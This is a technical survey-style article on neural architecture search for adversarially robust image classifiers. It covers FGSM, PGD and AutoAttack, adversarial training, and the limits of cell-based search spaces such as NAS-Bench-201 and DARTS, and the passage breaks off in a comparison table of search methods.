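# Neural architecture search for adversarially robust networks: cell-based search spaces and their limits

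## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and architecture search

Neural architecture search automates the design of artificial neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "ship", through a chain of simple operations whose numerical weights a training procedure adjusts. The architecture stays fixed during training and specifies which operations the network contains, their order, the width of each layer, and which outputs feed which inputs. Engineers long chose architectures by hand, whereas a search program generates candidates, scores them and returns the best it has found.

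Most architecture searches score a candidate network by its accuracy on ordinary images. Some also score it by how well it withstands adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

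An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. For an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class y, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as an image x′ that is at most a distance ε from x, has every pixel value between 0 and 1, and is not assigned to y. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Distance is usually measured by the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single value. Image files store each colour value in 256 levels, so the common budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

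Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the point with a purely linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and a budget of 8/255 the shift is about 96 times the size of an average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and derived from it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

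x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in one step. No other perturbation within the budget could raise the loss more if the loss were linear in the image, but it is not, so a direction that is right at x may be wrong eight levels away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to produce the best possible attack.

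Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single jump with many small steps and computes a new gradient before each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size η is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. The attacker usually starts at a random point within the budget rather than at x. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, four steps can move a pixel value from the original to the edge, and the remaining steps can undo unhelpful moves. PGD-20 is PGD with twenty steps.

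Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Some papers instead divide by the number of images that the network classified correctly before the attack, which gives a higher figure. If a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and 45 of those remain correct under attack, its robust accuracy is 45%, but dividing by 90 gives 50%.

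### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed. The gap between the two can be very large when the network's gradients are useless to the attacker, a condition called gradient masking.

The cross-entropy loss, the usual choice of L, shows how this can happen. The network converts its scores z into probabilities p, and the gradient of the loss is a sum in which the correct class has the coefficient p_y − 1 and every other class i has the coefficient pᵢ. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the highest score the highest, so the network gives the same answer for every image and has the same adversarial examples. But it also pushes p_y so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the other probabilities to 0. Every coefficient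 is then zero, and so is the gradient, which means that neither FGSM nor PGD moves the image and the network would appear robust in an evaluation with either attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the causes of obfuscated gradients into three kinds: gradients that are missing or wrong because an operation is not differentiable or is numerically unstable, gradients that vary at random because the network is randomised, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes unintentional cases in its definition of gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues note that the network's design can be the cause. An architecture search that rewards candidates for surviving a weak attack may therefore select architectures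 with uninformative gradients, and this would not be evident from the score alone.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a network may be masking its gradients. One is that FGSM beats PGD, even though PGD uses more information and can correct its earlier steps. Another is that an attacker who sees only the outputs (a black-box attack) does better than one who sees the architecture and weights (a white-box attack). A third is that random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. The last is that an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, when it should always succeed because the attacker could simply replace the picture. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a large fall in accuracy between a reasonable single-step attack and a stronger one. In that case the gradient at the original image doesn't lead to an adversarial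 example, but an attack that takes many small steps still finds one. None of these signs is conclusive, and a network may mask its gradients without showing them.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed, is a fixed set of four attacks meant to catch such failures without hand-tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. The first step is as large as 2ε, and at set checkpoints the program looks at whether the loss has kept rising; if not, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio:

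−(z_y − largest score among the wrong classes) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies both the top and the bottom of this fraction by 100, so its value stays the same and the rescaling described above no longer hides anything. AutoAttack uses a variant that pushes the image toward nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help the attack.

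Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack breaks 40 images out of 100 and another breaks 40 different ones. Robust accuracy would be 60% under either attack alone, but 20% under both. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it has since become the usual measure of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks that lists their robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

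### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst image within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over image–label pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum over δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

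FGSM and PGD are two ways for the attacker to approximately solve the maximisation inside the brackets. The trainer's task is to solve the minimisation outside them.

In each step of adversarial training, the program takes a small batch of training images, holds the weights fixed, and runs PGD on each image for, say, seven steps from a random starting point. It computes the loss on the resulting images with their original labels, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower this loss, as in standard training. The program then discards the altered images, and because the network has changed slightly, it must generate new adversarial examples for the next batch. Seven attack steps require seven gradient computations in addition to the one that updates the weights, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as standard training.

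If the loss were small for every permitted δ, no attack within the budget could fool the network on those images. Adversarial training does not guarantee this, because PGD may not find the highest loss. The quality of the inner attack therefore matters. Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the method practical, used FGSM and gave equal weight to the loss on clean and altered images. Liu and Jin (2021), in their review of the method in *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, explain that networks trained only against FGSM tend to remain vulnerable to iterative attacks. PGD became the usual choice. Protection is also specific to the kind of perturbation used in training, so training on L-infinity perturbations gives only limited protection when the attacker measures distance in another way.

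### What an architecture search consists of

In both kinds of training the architecture is a given, and only θ varies. Architecture search adds a choice on top. If a stands for an architecture and w*(a) for the weights that training would give it, the task is to

minimise over a the validation loss L_val(w*(a), a), where w*(a) minimises the training loss L_train(w, a)

The validation loss is computed on images held out from training. A search for robust networks replaces the ordinary loss with an adversarial one in the upper line, the lower line or both.

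Researchers describe any architecture search by three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the program can propose. The search strategy determines which of them to try next. Performance estimation scores each candidate, ideally without training it fully. The search space limits how good the result can be, since no strategy can find an architecture outside it.

### Two cell-based spaces

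Most search spaces in this field are cell-based. The program searches only for the internal design of a small module, called a cell, and copies it many times into a fixed outer structure. Researchers choose the number, order, width and connections of the cells before the search begins.

The smallest widely used example is NAS-Bench-201, which Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built so that they could train every network in it. Its cell has four nodes, numbered 0 to 3. Each node holds a feature map, a stack of grids of numbers that the network has computed from the image. Node 0 is the cell's input and node 3 its output. An edge runs from each node to every later one, which makes six edges, and each edge carries one of five operations:

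- a 3×3 convolution, which computes each new value from a position and its eight neighbours with trainable weights;
- a 1×1 convolution, which does the same from a single position;
- 3×3 average pooling, which averages each neighbourhood and has no weights;
- a skip connection, which passes the feature map on unchanged;
- zero, which in effect deletes the edge.

A node adds up whatever arrives on its incoming edges. To specify a cell is therefore to fill in six blanks, for instance like this:

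| Edge | Operation |
|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 3×3 convolution |
| 0 → 2 | 3×3 convolution |
| 1 → 2 | 3×3 average pooling |
| 0 → 3 | skip |
| 1 → 3 | 3×3 convolution |
| 2 → 3 | skip |

Node 1 is a convolution of the input. Node 2 is the sum of another convolution of the input and an average of node 1. The output, node 3, is the sum of the unchanged input, node 2, and a convolution of node 1.

Choosing one of five operations for each of six edges gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, but many of them perform the same computation. If edge 0 → 1 is a skip, node 1 is a copy of node 0, and swapping the operations on 0 → 2 and 1 → 2 changes nothing. If all three edges into node 3 are zero, the cell outputs nothing, regardless of the operations on the other three edges. This is true of 125 cells. Dong and Yang counted 12,751 distinct cells after merging the duplicates caused by skip connections, and 6,466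 after also merging those caused by zero.

NAS-Bench-201 builds a network by stacking fifteen copies of a cell in three groups of five. The network begins with a 3×3 convolution that produces 16 channels, followed by the first group. A fixed block before each of the other two groups halves the height and width of the feature map and doubles the number of channels, first to 32 and then to 64. After the last group, an averaging layer and a linear classifier produce the prediction. All fifteen copies have the same six operations in the same places, but each has its own learned weights.

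The DARTS space, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) used in *DARTS* and many later searches have adopted, is much larger. Its networks are built from normal cells, which keep the height and width of the feature map, and reduction cells, which halve them. Reduction cells sit one third and two thirds of the way through the network, and all the other cells are normal. Cells of the same kind share the same architecture.

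Each cell has seven nodes. Two are inputs that carry the outputs of the two preceding cells, four are intermediate, and one is the output, which concatenates the four intermediate feature maps. In the finished cell, every intermediate node receives exactly two edges from earlier nodes. The seven possible operations are 3×3 and 5×5 separable convolutions, which need less computation than standard ones, dilated versions of both, which leave gaps between the input positions they use, 3×3 maximum pooling, 3×3 average pooling, and a skip connection. An eighth operation, zero, is available only during the search. The four intermediate nodes have 1, 3, 6 and 10 possible pairs of sources, and each pair allows 7 × 7 combinations of operations, so there are 180 × 49⁴, or about 10⁹, possible cells. Pairing a normal cell with a reduction cell gives about 10¹⁸ combinations, including duplicates.

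Some searches use spaces that are not cell-based. In a whole-network space, which Liu and Jin call global, the program chooses the number of layers and the type and settings of each layer. It can therefore propose almost any network, which makes the space very large. Hierarchical spaces lie between cell-based and whole-network spaces. In these, the program searches at several levels, for example for layers, for blocks of layers, and for the arrangement of blocks. Cell-free search, another compromise, keeps a fixed row of cell positions but lets each position have its own internal structure.

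### Search strategies and the scoring of candidates

Gradient-based search treats the choice of operations as something that training can adjust. Its instrument is the supernet, one large network that contains every candidate as a sub-network. In DARTS each edge of the supernet carries all eight operations at once, and its output is a weighted mixture of theirs:

output(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] · o(x)

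The fraction in brackets is the share of operation o. Every α starts at zero, so each operation begins with a share of one eighth. A cell has 14 possible edges before any pruning, so 112 α values describe a normal cell and another 112 a reduction cell. The program then alternates between a small change to the α values to lower the loss on validation images and a small change to the ordinary weights to lower the loss on training images. Finding the ideal weights for each setting of α would take a full training run, so Liu and colleagues approximate them with a single training step. When the search ends, the program keeps each intermediate node's two strongest incoming operations, from two different sources, and discards the supernet's weights. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues searched with a network of eight cells and then trained a new one of twenty from scratch.

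*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) also calls the supernet the weight-sharing or one-shot model, because a convolution on a given edge has the same weights in every candidate that includes it. Sharing weights saves computation, but it is also the main reason to doubt the method. One set of weights can hardly be the best for all the candidates, as Dong and Yang observe, so a candidate's score inside the supernet may differ from its score after separate training. The finished cell also differs from the mixture that the program optimised.

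Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate architectures, scores them, copies good ones with small random changes (mutations), sometimes combines two parents, and drops weaker or older members. Each architecture must be encoded as a string of symbols. Liu and Jin, who search a space of normal and reduction cells similar to that of DARTS, encode an architecture as 32 numbers: each of the two cells has four nodes, each node has two inputs, and each input has one number for its operation and one for its source. Changing one number can replace a convolution with pooling or move an edge. Because evolutionary search only compares scores, it needs no gradient with respect to the architecture and can use quantities that have no useful gradient. It can also optimize clean and robust accuracy together without combining them into one score.

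Random search and local search are simpler still. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) lists both as common strategies, along with reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation. Random search draws candidates until the computing time runs out and keeps the best. Local search starts from one candidate, scores the neighbours that differ from it in a single choice, moves to a better one, and stops when no neighbour is better. A cell in NAS-Bench-201 has 24 such neighbours, because each of its six edges has four alternative operations. Random search also serves as a control. If an elaborate method does no better than random draws from the same space, its good results are due to the design of the space.

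Every search strategy requires a score for each candidate network. The dependable way to get one is to train the candidate fully and then test it. In NAS-Bench-201, full training means 200 passes through the training images. Faster estimates come from a short training run (Dong and Yang also supply results after 12 passes), from the shared weights of a supernet, or from a table of networks that others have already trained. Scoring for robustness also requires attacking every candidate. It may require adversarial training too, unless the target is intrinsic robustness, the robustness that an architecture shows after standard training with no other defence.

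## What repeating one cell saves and what it excludes

An architecture search has to score many candidate networks, and adversarial training makes each score take a lot of compute. Repeating a single cell throughout the network reduces the number of candidates, but it also excludes most possible networks from the search.

### Fewer candidates

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, searched for robust networks, which they call RobNets, in a space with fewer operations than the DARTS space but freer wiring. Their cell has two input nodes and four intermediate nodes. The first intermediate node can receive edges from two earlier nodes and the others from three, four and five, which makes 14 edges. Each edge can carry a 3×3 separable convolution, an identity operation (another name for a skip connection), both at once, or neither. Four options on each of 14 edges give

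4¹⁴ = 268,435,456 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁸

possible cells. Guo and colleagues subtract the empty cell and round the result to 10⁸.

If all the cells in a network are copies of one design, there are as many possible networks as cell designs, about 10⁸. If each of L cells may have its own design, the number grows to about (10⁸)^L. With eight independent cells, there are 4¹¹², or about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷, possible networks. A search that scores candidates one at a time can cover very little of either space. Guo and colleagues sampled 1,000 networks with a shared cell, about one in 270,000 of those possible. The same sample size would cover a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁵ of the space with eight independent cells.

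The increase is smaller for gradient-based search, which adjusts a supernet instead of going through candidates one by one. A DARTS supernet of eight cells has 2 × 112 = 224 α values, and eight independent cells would need 8 × 112 = 896. The number of ordinary weights would stay the same, since each copy of a cell already has its own. But each α would depend on the gradient from only one position in the network, whereas each α in a shared normal cell combines gradients from six.

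### The cost of adversarial training

A large number of candidates matters more when each one takes a lot of compute to train. In *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training* (2024), Wu, Liu and colleagues adversarially trained every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, with 50 passes through the training images in batches of 256 and seven PGD steps per batch. On CIFAR-10, each pass takes 196 batches, so training updates each network's weights 9,800 times. Standard training would need one gradient computation per update, or 9,800 in total. The seven attack steps raise that to 78,400, eight times as many. The increase in compute may be slightly less than eightfold, because the attack steps need gradients only for the image, not the weights.

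According to Liu and Jin, PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes about 80 hours. At that rate, training 1,000 candidates one after another would take about nine years. They also describe a faster method that uses a single FGSM step from a random starting point, and they rate it about as effective as PGD. It needs two gradient computations per update instead of eight, so part of the 80 hours is due to the choice of PGD.

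Wu and colleagues trained 6,466 networks on three datasets with three random seeds each, for a total of 58,194 training runs. Each combination of dataset and seed took about 34 hours on 350 NVIDIA T4 GPUs, so all nine took about 107,100 GPU hours (34 × 350 × 9). That averages about 1.84 GPU hours per run, including evaluation. The networks were small and the training was short. With 200 passes over the data, the number Dong and Yang used in their standard training, the total could have reached about 430,000 GPU hours.

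The table applies the figure of 1.84 GPU hours to every candidate in four spaces, with one training run each.

| Search space | Networks | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, one shared cell | 6,466 | 11,900 |
| NAS-Bench-201, a separate cell for each of the three groups | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 5.0 × 10¹¹ |
| RobNet, one shared cell | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| RobNet, eight independent cells | 2.7 × 10⁶⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁶⁷ |

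The RobNet figures are too low because those networks are larger. Unlike any search, a complete tabulation trains every candidate, so it is feasible only in the smallest cell-based spaces. If each group in NAS-Bench-201 had its own cell, tabulating the space would take the same 350 GPUs about 160,000 years.

A supernet avoids separate training runs, but adversarial training multiplies its computation too. In DARTS, every gradient computation passes through seven operations on each of 14 edges, or 98 per cell, not counting the zero operation. Guo and colleagues cut the list to separable convolution, identity and zero to make adversarial training less demanding, which leaves at most 28 operations per cell. The computation needed for training thus limits which operations a cell can contain as well as the number of different cells.

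### Other reasons for using cells

Cells became popular before robustness was a common goal. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, report that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks in an early search over whole networks, or about 400,000 to 540,000 GPU hours, without any adversarial training. When Zoph and other colleagues later searched only for cells, they estimated that the search was seven times as fast, and the networks it found performed better. Elsken and colleagues add that repeating a building block has also worked well in hand-made designs. The best-known example is the residual network, or ResNet, a stack of similar blocks in which skip connections carry each block's input past its convolutions.

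Because a cell can be copied any number of times, researchers can also search with a smaller network than the final one. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, searched with 8 cells and 24 initial channels, then built the final network from 20 cells with 64 initial channels. The computation in an ordinary convolution grows with the product of its input and output channels, so the larger network needs roughly 20/8 × (64/24)² ≈ 18 times as much computation per image as a network of the same cells at the smaller size. Guo and colleagues also enlarged one of their networks from 6.9 to 33.4 million parameters (trainable weights) by adding channels and cells, without another search. A search for eight independent cells doesn't allow this, because it produces eight designs and no rule for the other twelve cells of a twenty-cell network.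 Enlarging a network this way assumes that a cell that is good in a small network is also good in a large one, which isn't always true.

The same flexibility helps when researchers move a design to another dataset. Zoph and colleagues found cells on CIFAR-10 and used them on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Guo and colleagues also searched only on CIFAR-10 and trained the resulting architectures on three other datasets. According to *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019), changing the number of filters (the channels a convolution produces) in a whole-network design is easy, but deepening the network or adapting it to images of another size is not.

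Researchers also use cell-based spaces out of convenience and custom. In *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022) examined 24 papers that proposed new search methods at three leading conferences in 2020 and 2021. Of these, 19 reported at least some of their main results in the DARTS space or a close variant, and 14 reported results only in such spaces. Ou and colleagues observe that almost all gradient-based searches for robust networks also use the DARTS space. A newcomer who uses it can reuse published code and compare results directly with earlier papers.

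Public collections of trained networks add to this advantage. A search that looks up 150 networks in the table of Wu and colleagues avoids about 276 GPU hours of adversarial training. NAS-Bench-301 provides the measured accuracies of more than 50,000 networks from the DARTS space under standard training, and a program that predicts the accuracy of the rest. Researchers in other fields also use these collections. In *On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 2,678 architectures from NAS-Bench-301 to study attacks that reveal whether an image was in a network's training data.

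### Networks that a repeated cell rules out

Identical cells and a fixed outer structure each exclude networks that use only permitted operations.

NAS-Bench-201 requires all fifteen cells in a network to be identical. This excludes a network with a 3×3 convolution on edge 0 → 3 in its first ten cells and a skip connection there in its last five, even though the space permits each of those cells and the outer structure. If the cell could differ between the three groups of five, only about one in 42 million of the resulting networks would have the same cell in all three groups and so belong to the original space.

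Ou and colleagues give a similar example for the DARTS space, a network with separable convolutions near the input and dilated convolutions near the output. The separate reduction cell helps only a little, because it allows different operations at two positions while the normal cells in the first third of the network must still match those in the last third. To include such networks, Ou and colleagues replaced the normal cell with two types, one before the second reduction cell and one after it. Together with a change in the channel widths, this gave higher clean and robust accuracy than a single normal cell type with the usual widths. Their space has three cell types with about 10⁹ possible forms each, so it has about 10²⁷ combinations instead of 10¹⁸. The idea that layers should differ also appears outside work on robustness. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* describes earlier work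 on networks for mobile phones based on the hypothesis that a network needs diverse layers to be both accurate and fast.

A fixed outer structure also determines how depth is distributed. The longest chain in a NAS-Bench-201 cell can have at most three convolutions, which gives a chain of 45 through all fifteen cells, while a cell with only one gives a chain of 15. Each group of five cells always contributes a third of the total. NAS-Bench-201 includes only one of the 91 ways to divide fifteen cells among three groups with at least one cell in each, so it excludes, for example, a network with seven cells in the first group, five in the second and three in the third.

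Width is also fixed. The number of channels usually doubles from each group to the next, in the proportion 1 : 2 : 4, which excludes a network with 16, 32 and 32 channels. Ou and colleagues used 1 : 2 : 2 instead. The number of halvings is fixed too, so NAS-Bench-201 has no network that halves the feature map three times. Whole-network spaces can vary all of this, and *Neural Architecture Search by Learning a Hierarchical Search Space* (2025) describes them as generally more expressive and more challenging than cell-based ones.

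Long-range connections are missing as well. A NAS-Bench-201 cell receives only the output of the part of the network just before it, and a DARTS cell receives the outputs of the two preceding cells. Neither space contains a network in which the second cell sends its output directly to the ninth, which works at a lower resolution, or one in which two parallel branches process the image at different resolutions and merge near the end. A row of twenty cells has 153 pairs more than two places apart. If a search could include or omit a direct connection for each pair, there would be 2¹⁵³, or about 10⁴⁶, possible wirings, even with identical cells throughout.

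Copying one cell rules out only the use of different operations in early and late parts of the network. A search could use the same cell everywhere and still vary the depth and width of the groups, or the connections between cells. That would make the space hierarchical. Elsken and colleagues describe the cell-based space as a hierarchical space with three levels (operations, cells and the arrangement of cells), with the top level fixed by hand. They recommend optimising the cell and its arrangement together, because otherwise researchers may have to engineer the arrangement manually after the search has found a good cell.

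Compute requirements don't rule this out under standard training. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a survey of search methods, describes Once-for-All, a supernet whose sub-networks differ in depth, width and convolution size. Training it on ImageNet took around 1,200 GPU hours. If adversarial training with seven PGD steps multiplied that by eight, the total would be about 9,600 GPU hours, less than a tenth of what Wu and colleagues used for their table.

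### Networks that only the operation list rules out

A cell can contain any operation that researchers include in the search, but most lists of operations are short and similar. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, point out that an "operation" in nearly all popular spaces is a package of three steps, and that the search can change only the middle one. A typical package applies the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, then a 1×1 convolution, and then batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using its mean and variance over a batch of images. Such a space therefore excludes versions of its networks that replace ReLU with a smooth activation function or normalise before the convolution. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the position of normalisation as an example of a choice that searches in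 other kinds of space can vary, separately for each block.

Adding these choices to a cell is easy, but it makes the space much larger. Suppose each of the two convolutions in NAS-Bench-201 could use any of three activation functions, two kinds of normalisation and two layer orders. Each convolution would then have twelve versions, and the full list of operations, including pooling, skip and zero, would grow from 5 to 27. The number of ways to fill the cell's six edges would rise from 15,625 to 27⁶, or about 390 million.

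Operation lists also commonly omit attention, in which every position of the feature map takes a weighted average over all the others. Neither NAS-Bench-201 nor the DARTS space contains a network with attention on even one edge of each cell. The lists also differ from paper to paper. Liu and Jin allow a 7×7 separable convolution, which the DARTS list lacks, and Guo and colleagues leave out average pooling, which the DARTS list includes. A missing operation may therefore result from the choice of list rather than from the use of a repeated cell.

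Norm-bounded layers are harder to accommodate. Their weights are constrained so that the output never changes by more than the input does, which is a useful property against small perturbations. Researchers could add such a layer to the operation list, but that would not make the whole network norm-bounded. A node that adds up three norm-bounded edges can change by three times as much as its input. The first convolution and the final classifier, which belong to the outer structure, could amplify the change further. To keep the bound for the whole network, researchers would also have to redesign parts that a cell-based search leaves fixed.

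### How much of the cell matters

Counting the cells in the space means treating each one as a real alternative. Wan and colleagues tested whether this holds in the DARTS space, using the networks in NAS-Bench-301, which came from more than ten search methods and random sampling. They focused on the best 5%, or 2,589 networks.

They first measured how important each operation in these cells was. For each operation, they averaged the change in accuracy across all the cells that differ from the original only in that operation's type or in one of its connections. Training all those cells would have taken too much computation, so they used accuracies predicted by NAS-Bench-301. They counted an operation as important if the average change was more than 0.1 percentage points, about the size of the random variation between training runs. Most operations fell below that threshold.

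To check the predictions, Wan and colleagues took 30 of the top architectures and replaced their operations one after another with the zero operation, retraining the networks each time. The normal and reduction cells together have 16 operations. Starting with the least important, they had to remove six on average before accuracy fell significantly. Removing almost half of the operations in this order lowered accuracy only as much as removing the two most important ones.

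Giving the reduction cell its own design had little effect on accuracy. In another 30 architectures, copying the normal cell's design into the reduction cell did not significantly change accuracy, but copying the reduction cell's design into the normal cell did. Searching for two cells instead of one squares the size of the space, from about 10⁹ to about 10¹⁸, so most of the nominal size of the DARTS space comes from a choice with little effect. Of the seven operations, only the two separable convolutions and the skip connection were regularly important, while the two dilated convolutions and the two kinds of pooling almost never were.

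The good cells also resembled one another. In 98.5% of the top architectures, a skip connection carried one of the cell's inputs past other operations, as in a residual network. Wan and colleagues would expect this pattern in only about half of randomly drawn cells. They then drew cells at random under two rules: the first intermediate node receives skip connections from both inputs, and every other operation is a separable convolution. These rules leave 11,520 possible cells out of about 10⁹. The average predicted error of 100 such architectures was within the best 1% of networks in NAS-Bench-301.

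At full size, two of these random architectures misclassified 2.27% and 2.29% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Nine architectures from published search methods had error rates between 2.27% and 2.92% when Wan and colleagues retrained them in the same way. On ImageNet, the two random architectures also did about as well as the best published ones. The complicated searches gained little or nothing over random sampling with two simple rules. Wan and colleagues found less redundancy in the much smaller NAS-Bench-201 space, where average pooling was the only superfluous operation.

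They conclude that researchers have over-engineered the cells and under-engineered the connections between them, and they suggest simpler cells with a freer outer structure. However, they looked for common features among networks that existing methods had found, and good networks of another kind may exist, a limit they acknowledge in part. Their evidence also concerns clean accuracy after standard training, and an operation that contributes nothing to clean accuracy may still contribute to robustness. Dilated convolutions are an example, since the search by Ou and colleagues, which rewarded both clean accuracy and robustness, often chose them for the cells near the output.

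### A preference for fast training

Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, found a bias toward wide, shallow cells. They compared the wiring of five well-known cells found by different methods, and all five were among the widest and shallowest in their search spaces. They define a cell's depth as the number of connections on the longest path from an input to the output, and its width as, roughly, the total number of channels in the nodes that take data directly from the cell's inputs. In a cell with four intermediate nodes of c channels each, the greatest possible width is 4c and the smallest possible depth is 2. The published DARTS cell has a width of 3.5c and a depth of 3.

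Shu and colleagues randomly rewired cells, including the DARTS cell, while keeping their operations, and trained the results. Wide and shallow cells learned faster and more steadily. At a high learning rate, one of the deeper variants of the DARTS cell did not learn at all. When they kept the wiring and chose new operations at random, training speed hardly changed. Many search methods score candidates long before training is complete, so a cell that learns quickly has an advantage even if it ends up no better than the others.

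A searched cell is often no better than a rewired version of itself. Shu and colleagues trained 13 rewired variants of each published cell to completion, and for every cell except AmoebaNet's, at least one variant reached higher test accuracy than the original. They also rewired the five original cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. This lowered the error of all five on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, but raised the error of four on CIFAR-10 and of all five on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

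This bias comes from early scoring, so it would persist in a space without cells if the search still scored candidates after brief training. Searches for robust networks may be especially prone to it, because adversarial training takes so much computation that researchers have a strong reason to cut it short. Guo and colleagues, for example, took each sampled network's weights from a supernet and trained the network for only three more passes. However, Shu and colleagues did not test adversarial training, and wide, shallow cells may not learn faster under it.

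Researchers also introduce bias when they design the space. White and colleagues note that good architectures are easier to find in a small space with many hand-picked decisions, but that a large space of simple components, though slower to search, may contain novel ones. *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) calls this bias the main disadvantage of cell-based spaces, because the search may miss better architectures.

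### From missing networks to better networks

Counting the omitted architectures cannot show whether they are better. A space with independent cells contains every network with identical cells, so its most robust network must be at least as robust as the best one in the smaller space. The difference could be large or zero. A search may still do worse in the larger space, because it covers a smaller share of the networks and has less information about each choice.

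Excluding an architecture from a search space doesn't always exclude the functions it can compute. A 3×3 convolution can do the same thing as a 1×1 convolution if training sets the weights for the eight neighbouring positions to zero. NAS-Bench-201 excludes networks that switch from 3×3 to 1×1 convolutions in their later cells, but the same network with 3×3 convolutions in every cell can compute all the same functions. The excluded network might still be easier to train or more robust, because it has fewer weights. To find out, researchers have to train networks from inside and outside the cell-based space under the same conditions and test them against the same attacks.

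## Searches within the cell-based space

Most searches for robust networks keep the repeated cell but change the search objective, either replacing accuracy on clean images with a measure of robustness or combining the two. The methods differ in the robustness measure they use and in how much adversarial training they involve.

### Where adversarial training enters

Researchers can use adversarial training at three points. During the search, they can update the supernet's shared weights on adversarial examples, so that every candidate inherits adversarially trained weights. They can also score candidates on adversarial examples, sometimes after a few passes of adversarial training for each one. After the search, they can adversarially train the final network.

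Almost every method ends with adversarial training, because cells from robust searches give little protection without it. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced a search method called RACL and tested the resulting network after standard training and after adversarial training. After standard training, it classified 97.44% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 50.53% under FGSM and 1.93% under PGD with ten steps. The DARTS network, whose search considered only clean accuracy, scored 0.12% under the same PGD attack. After adversarial training, RACL scored 49.34% under PGD-20 and DARTS 44.91%, a wider gap than after standard training.

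*AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) trains the supernet on clean images and includes a mathematical measure of sensitivity in the search objective. RACL and *DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie) do the same with other measures. Other methods, which attack images throughout the search, include RobNet, RNAS (Qian, Huang and colleagues, *Robust Network Architecture Search via Feature Distortion Restraining*), Wsr-NAS (Cheng, Li and colleagues, *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness*) and the evolutionary search of Liu and Jin.

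| Method | Training during the search | Basis for choosing the architecture | Training of the final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRush | standard | clean loss and curvature of the loss | adversarial |
| RACL | standard | clean loss and a Lipschitz bound | adversarial |
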